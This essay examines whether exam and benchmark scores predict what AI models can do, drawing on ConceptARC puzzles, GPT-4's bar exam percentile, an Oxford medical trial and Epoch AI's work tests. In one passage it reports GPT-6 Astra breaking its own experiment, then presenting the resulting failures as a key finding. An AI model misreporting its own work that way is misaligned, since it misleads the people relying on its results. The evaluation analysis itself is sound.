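Mitchell's claim in the Yale Review that one skill doesn't predict similar skills in AI seems to conflict with how models score across tests. In people, scores on different tests of mental ability have an average correlation of about 0.45 to 0.50, according to *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023). For language models, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found an average of 0.56 across tasks, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found 0.82 across benchmarks. One exception was the correlation between scores for writing code and for hard general knowledge, which was only 0.04, although some of the pairings relied on as few as five models. On the whole, models that score higher than others on one test tend to score higher on other tests too, and this pattern is stronger in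 models than in people.

These correlations compare models with one another, but Mitchell is worried about uneven abilities within a single model. Suppose three models score 60%, 70% and 80% on written anatomy questions, and 10%, 20% and 30% on labelled diagrams. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly. But an examiner who expected each model to do about as well on the diagrams as on the written questions, as a student might, would overestimate every model's diagram score by 50 points. The correlation helps someone choose between models, but it doesn't justify reading a model's score as if it were a student's.

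Sühr and colleagues also warn that high correlations may reflect only the models' size and the amount of text used to train them, which may or may not amount to intelligence. They want researchers to develop tests for machines from scratch. This is difficult because calibrating a test requires a population of models to try it on. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, but many were variants of the same few, and new models may differ from all of them.

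### Right answers, unintended rules

Another way to find out what a test measures is to ask test-takers how they got their answers. Mitchell's group did this with ConceptARC, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few grids before and after some change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle involves a simple idea such as "inside and outside".

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues gave 480 of these puzzles to three reasoning models and asked for both the rule and the finished grid. The models received each grid as a table of digits, with one digit per colour. OpenAI's o3 got 76% of the grids right, compared with 73% for people.

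In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to take the numbers that appeared least often, sort them, and return the second smallest. This rule fitted the examples and gave the right answer, but it ignores position and could have failed with different colours. According to Mitchell's summary, models stated the intended rule for about 70% of their right answers, and people for about 90%. In the paper's latest version, about 27% of right answers from o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with 19% for Claude and 7% for people.

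Beger and colleagues couldn't classify about 19% of the rules behind people's right answers, for instance because they were unclear. If all of those were shortcuts, the human figure for shortcuts would be about 26%, nearly the same as o3's. That's unlikely, since people often explain themselves badly, but it makes the true gap uncertain. People also saw colours instead of digits, so they couldn't have used Claude's trick. Beger and colleagues reply that other researchers had taken high scores in this same digit format as evidence of humanlike reasoning, and that they object to that inference. This is a good answer to those researchers, but it doesn't make the comparison with people fair.

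When the models got pictures instead of digits, the problem reversed, and they often understood the puzzle but produced the wrong grid. With software tools, o3 produced the right grid for only 29% of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40%. The figures for Gemini were 6% and 24%. Psychologists distinguish performance, which is what someone does on a given task, from competence, which is the ability they have. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from this that one test result can neither establish an ability nor rule it out.

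These models are now old. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, November 2026) tested newer ones on 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten grids to solve. It used only models that anyone can download, so the results don't cover the strongest commercial ones. The best model got 63% of the grids right, but every model solved all ten grids in fewer than 24% of the puzzles. If the best model had either fully grasped each rule or missed it completely, it would have solved all ten in about 63% of the puzzles. If it had had an independent 63% chance on each grid, it would have done so in about 1%. The actual result falls between these two figures, so the models often had a rule that worked on some grids and not others.

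Mondorf and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity. Puzzles that involved the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, produced similar activity even when the puzzles looked very different. Puzzles that shared one of the test's official concepts, such as "inside and outside", mostly did not produce similar activity. So the models seem to form general ideas, but not necessarily the ones the test's designers had in mind.

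### Mitchell's six principles

Mitchell thinks AI researchers should borrow their methods from psychologists who study babies and animals, since neither can be assumed to think like an adult human. Her essay proposes six principles:

1. Watch for your own tendency to see human qualities in things that aren't human.
2. Be sceptical of every explanation, including your own, and run control experiments to rule out others.
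3. Vary the questions.
4. Find out how the system gets its answers.
5. Separate performance from competence.
6. Study the mistakes, and publish results that disappoint you.

Mitchell considers the second perhaps the most important. Clever Hans was a German horse who tapped out answers to arithmetic problems with his hoof, and in 1904 an official inquiry decided that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then showed that Hans failed whenever the questioner didn't know the answer or Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans was stopping when he saw tiny changes in the questioner's expression. More arithmetic problems of the same kind would never have revealed this, because Hans would have kept getting them right.

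### Double standards

Arvind Narayanan acknowledges that exams are imperfect for people too. He told VentureBeat that bar exams put too much weight on subject knowledge and too little on practical skills, which are hard to test in a standardised way. But he and Sayash Kapoor argue that memorisation makes the problem worse for models.

A related complaint is that sceptics move the goalposts: they name a test that no machine will pass, then decide it never mattered when one does. No More Marking's *What is the right way of assessing AI?*, a post from a company that assesses pupils' writing, finds some merit in this complaint but denies that it applies to exams. It quotes Daniel Koretz, a Harvard expert on educational testing, who wrote that scores are "valuable only insofar as they support conclusions about the larger domains of interest", a rule that examiners already apply to people when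 they disqualify someone for cheating.

That answers the complaint, but the post goes too far in adding that a model's pass is uninformative until we know how the model did it. Nobody knows in much detail how people pass exams either. We trust the bar exam to the extent that people who pass it turn out to be decent lawyers, and we could come to trust a model's score in the same way. The charge of moving goalposts is fair, though, when a sceptic won't say what evidence would be enough.

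Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, accuse sceptics of a different double standard. They accept that a good score may not reflect real ability, but they think researchers are too quick to assume that a bad score reflects a lack of it. In one study, people beat language models at handling complicated nested sentences, but only the people had been given instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

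Mitchell makes the same point in her fifth principle. Millière and Rathkopf's other charge is harder for her to answer. They call it "mechanistic chauvinism" to assume that a model lacks real ability just because its method differs from ours. If a model learns a way of adding that works for any numbers, they argue, it can add, however strange the method. A giant table of memorised sums wouldn't count, because it would fail on new ones.

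Marking a model down for not stating the "intended" rule in ConceptARC would be chauvinism if the model's rule were merely odd. Beger and colleagues say they don't count unintended rules as incorrect, and the problem with Claude's rule is that it depends on which digit stands for which colour. The best way to settle such cases is to try the rule on more grids, as Mondorf and colleagues did, instead of asking whether it sounds like something a person would say. By that standard, some of the unintended rules might turn out to be good.

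Human exams can also miss things that models do well. No profession tests next-word prediction, so a model could be far better than people at that, and at many other untested things, without scoring any higher. This suggests that exams understate what models can do, but it also implies that they are the wrong instrument for measuring it. Millière and Rathkopf suggest that researchers start with human abilities, because they have to start somewhere, and revise the list as they learn how the models work. The resulting list may not describe people very well.

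## Whether exam scores predict professional work

A licensing board could check its exam by tracking how well the people who passed do the job. Mitchell thinks somebody has to do the same for AI systems. She wrote in The Yale Review that any predictive value these tests have for people "may not be applicable to LLMs", and made the stronger claim that performance on benchmarks "rarely predicts an AI system's actual capabilities in the real world".

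An employer may want an exam to predict whether a candidate who scores 90% will do the job well, or only whether she will do it better than a candidate who scores 70%. A test can be useful for comparing candidates even if it is useless for predicting whether any one of them will do the job well.

### Law

GPT-4's bar exam result is hard to interpret even as an exam score. OpenAI put it around the top 10% of test-takers. Martínez, in *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, found no source for that figure in OpenAI's technical report, and the organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles. The figure most likely came from an unofficial conversion of scores to percentiles, based on a February sitting in Illinois. Most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July. The median February score was about 264 out of 400, compared with about 282 in July, so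 GPT-4's 298 ranks higher against February test-takers than against July ones.

Martínez worked out where the same score would fall in other groups:

| Compared with | Percentile, whole exam | Percentile, essays only |
|---|---|---|
| February test-takers | about 90th | not calculated |
| July test-takers | about 68th | about 48th |
| First-time test-takers | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| Those who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

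The last two rows are estimates, which assume that scores follow a bell curve.

Half of the 400 points are for multiple-choice questions and half for essays. GPT-4 got 158 on the multiple choice and 140 on the essays. First-time test-takers average 143.8 on the multiple choice, and Martínez assumed the same average for the essays, because the examiners scale the two halves to match. GPT-4 therefore scored about 14 points above average on the multiple choice and about 4 below on the essays. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score, but he found problems with how OpenAI's collaborators had graded the essays, so the essay score is less certain.

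Even the lowest overall figure, the 48th percentile, would put GPT-4 about level with a typical person who had just qualified, but a law firm couldn't infer from this whether GPT-4 could do that person's work. Martínez doubts that the bar exam is a good proxy for legal skill even in people, since it tests general rules rather than the law of any one state, and answering multiple-choice questions isn't part of a lawyer's job. He adds that people take the exam without books, while GPT-4 was trained on so much text that it is effectively taking an open-book exam.

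Tests based on legal work are more relevant. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 206 professional tasks in 11 fields, including law, which the analyst firm SemiAnalysis built with 14 specialist suppliers. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall in November 2026. But that ranking combines law with fields like chip design and trading, and the same model did badly at software engineering, so a law firm can't reliably judge the model's legal work from its overall result.

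### Medicine

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has claimed that ChatGPT is "a better diagnostician than most doctors in the world". Mitchell replies in The Yale Review that such comparisons rest on benchmarks rather than on long assessments in real-life settings.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an Oxford-led trial that came closer to real life. The 1,298 participants, all adults in the UK, each read descriptions of a patient's symptoms and history, named the conditions that might be responsible, and chose what to do on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had written the ten cases and agreed on the best course of action, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The team randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally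 use at home, which for most people was a search engine or a trusted website.

Given the full case, the models alone named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time, while people using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the people using the models. The models alone chose the correct next step in 56.3% of cases. Their users did so in less than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

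During the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition only 66% to 73% of the time, partly because people left things out. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. People also often failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and the conditions in people's final answers were correct only slightly more often. The models made mistakes too. When two people described symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

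An exam question avoids most of this because it already includes the details that matter. Doctors learn to ask for missing details, and an examiner can hope that a human candidate has learned to do so elsewhere. To see whether exam questions would have revealed the problem, Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 licensing-style questions about the same conditions. The scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did using the models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%. Some of these comparisons are noisy (only six questions covered tinnitus, for example), but a gap that large is hard to explain by noise.

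The models knew some medicine, since they had named the conditions in cases that the researchers wrote for the study, which could not have been in their training text. Bean and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which doctors with AI help did little or no better than doctors without it, and both did worse than the AI alone. In the Oxford trial, the combination of model and user failed. No participants in the trial chatted with a human doctor, so it doesn't show how much better a doctor would have done with the same vague messages. The team collected its data in 2024, and newer models may be better at asking questions. But Bean and colleagues think it unclear whether higher benchmark scores will lead to better results with real users.

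### Checking the work itself

Utah is trying another way to decide how far to trust a medical AI. Becker's Hospital Review reported in October 2026 that the state had approved a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

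This resembles how a hospital treats a junior doctor, and it doesn't assume that the AI learned medicine as a student would. Ruling out rare mistakes takes many cases, though. An AI that made a serious error with 3% of patients would still have about a 5% chance of making none in the first 100 (0.97¹⁰⁰). After 500 patients without an error, the same reasoning would rule out error rates above about 0.6%. That may be good enough for acne cream but not for heart drugs, and a good record with acne would be little evidence of how well the AI handles anything else.

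A reviewing physician may also miss information that the patient never gave the AI, and such omissions were a large part of the problem in the Oxford trial. Still, Utah's physicians are examining the AI's decisions for real patients, which no licensing exam does.

### What the models went on to do

The best case against Mitchell is the work AI models have done since taking the exams. By late 2026, leading models were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They had also settled well-known open questions in mathematics and computer science. In *The Exponential Time Refutation*, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2026) described how OpenAI's AI disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October. This widely used assumption held that the time needed to solve a basic logic problem grows exponentially with the problem's size. In November, a research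 system running an Anthropic model proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum computers, on the third day of a run.

These results are much stronger evidence of ability than an exam pass, because a system with no mathematical ability would almost certainly fail. Nobody had published proofs of these results for a model to memorise, and a program that checks every step would reject a fluent but empty argument.

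People at the leading companies also act as though the ability is real. In a survey for OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep their coding agents, models that write and run code on their own. The question was hypothetical and OpenAI sells such agents, but 40% is a large share of a team.

People who took the exam passes of 2023 as a sign that language models were acquiring real abilities were partly right, but the exams were a poor guide to which abilities would come. ChatGPT could write a decent essay on constitutional law while making mistakes in sixth-grade arithmetic, yet AI's most impressive successes have since come in mathematics. The later models are different systems with much more training, so the theorems they have proved do not establish that ChatGPT understood the law.

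### Has general intelligence arrived?

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist, went further in a *Nature* commentary in February 2026. They argued that current models already have general intelligence of the human kind, according to the summary and quotations in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. They use a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They point out that we judge whether other people understand by their conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads. In their view, "no single test is definitive", but the evidence adds up. They think we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than we already have for the models.

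In the comments on Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that we know more about other people than their behaviour. We also know that they are human and, usually, that nobody is feeding them the answers. He compares this to judging fruit at a grocer's, where a quick look is normally enough, unless you know that somebody has been making convincing fakes. A giant table listing a good reply to every possible question would pass any typed test, but he thinks nobody would call it intelligent.

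Like Mitchell, Maudlin thinks the same behaviour can support different conclusions depending on who or what produced it. But he goes further than her argument requires, because he would not accept even excellent output alone as proof of intelligence. Someone hiring a lawyer can ignore whether good work proves intelligence, provided the work stays good when the cases change.

Daniel Story, another commenter, found the definition of intelligence "shifty" because it starts with nearly everything humans can do, but when critics bring up tasks that need a body, Chen and his co-authors call this an anthropocentric bias. Will Conner thought they dealt too quickly with the objection that general intelligence requires forming one's own goals. Chen and his co-authors concede that current models don't do this, but reply that an oracle that only answers questions could still be intelligent.

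Exam passes add up as evidence of skill only to the extent that the exams are independent. In the invented example from earlier, the exam is so easy to pass by recall that skilled test-takers are only 1.125 times as likely to pass as unskilled ones. Ten passes on independent exams of that kind would raise the probability of skill from 50% to about 76%, because 1.125¹⁰ is about 3.2. If the same trick works on all ten exams, the ten passes provide little more evidence than one. A long list of exam results is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, while a new theorem or a working piece of software adds evidence of a different kind.

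### Benchmarks and a day's work

If scores on different tests rise together, a single number might fairly summarize what a model can do. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, built its *Epoch Capabilities Index* on this idea. It combines many benchmarks into one scale to compare models over time.

The subject scores mostly stay close to the overall score. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower overall, at 164, but higher in software engineering, at 167. Epoch estimates that the best score rises by about 14 points a year, so Claude's three-point lead in software engineering is worth roughly two and a half months of progress, which is small but enough to make it the better model for programming.

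Epoch then gave six of the models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee's work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch would have rejected every piece of the models' work or sent it back for changes.

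Some of the mistakes would have embarrassed a competent researcher. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of other models' answers so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. Although Fable 5.1 was given plenty of examples of Epoch's style, it made a chart too cluttered to read easily. The models did better on well-defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement.

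A model that scores 65% may rarely produce usable work. Suppose a task has ten requirements and the model has an independent 65% chance of meeting each. It will meet all ten about 1% of the time. If its chance per requirement rises to 95%, it will succeed about 60% of the time, and at 99% it will succeed about 90% of the time. Real requirements aren't independent, but the example shows how a model could improve steadily for years while remaining useless for a job, and then become useful quite quickly.

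However, Epoch's result excludes a basic chart-making task. Hong and colleagues removed it from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If researchers remove the tasks that models can do, the models will always fail the ones that remain. Fable 5.1's success on the removed task is evidence of real usefulness, even though it doesn't count towards the score.

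Hong (2026) reached the same verdict on newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, finding that none of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index.

Results on freelance work are similar but have improved faster. The Remote Labor Index measures how often human judges rate an AI's work on paid projects, such as architectural drawings and web apps, as at least as good as a professional's. The best system met that standard on 2.5% of projects when the index came out, and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1. That is a sixfold increase, though some of the gain may have come from better software around the model. A paying client would probably still reject about five in six of the AI's projects.

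### Uneven skills

*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models as "jagged", meaning that they match experts on many hard tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. The researchers, who all work at Google DeepMind, argue that it is important to measure this unevenness accurately.

An AI agent's success at one kind of task can be a poor guide to its success at another. OpenAI estimated that between August and mid-October 2026, its own research agents succeeded without human help at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

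But the difference in success rates may not reflect jaggedness, because writing that code may be harder for people too, and the figures include no human success rates for comparison. The agents are also improving quickly. In October they finished unaided 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, they finished 35%, up from 13%. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so some of the increase might reflect better delegation.

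### Is "rarely predicts" right?

Mitchell is right if she means that a benchmark score doesn't show how well a model will do a job. In the Oxford trial, models that could name the illness 95% of the time were no help to the people using them. The two models that led Epoch's index in November 2026 did not meet its standard for employees.

Her claim is too strong if it means that better scores don't go with better work. The two models that did best on Epoch's tasks in October were also at or near the top of its index. As benchmark scores have risen, AI has become able to complete a larger share of freelance projects, and OpenAI's agents finish a larger share of research tasks alone. Scores in a particular subject may also be informative. GPT-6 Astra trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering on Epoch's index, and Astra's successor did badly at software engineering on SemiAnalysis's separate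 tasks. A proper study of predictive validity would need scores and work results for many models, but this evidence suggests a stronger link than "rarely" implies.

The quality of the test matters too. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch graded four new benchmarks in October and judged three of them flawed. On medical exams, the best models also now get nearly the same scores. Four models scored within two percentage points of one another on the Japanese exams, so a hospital choosing among them could learn very little from those scores about which would be best with patients.
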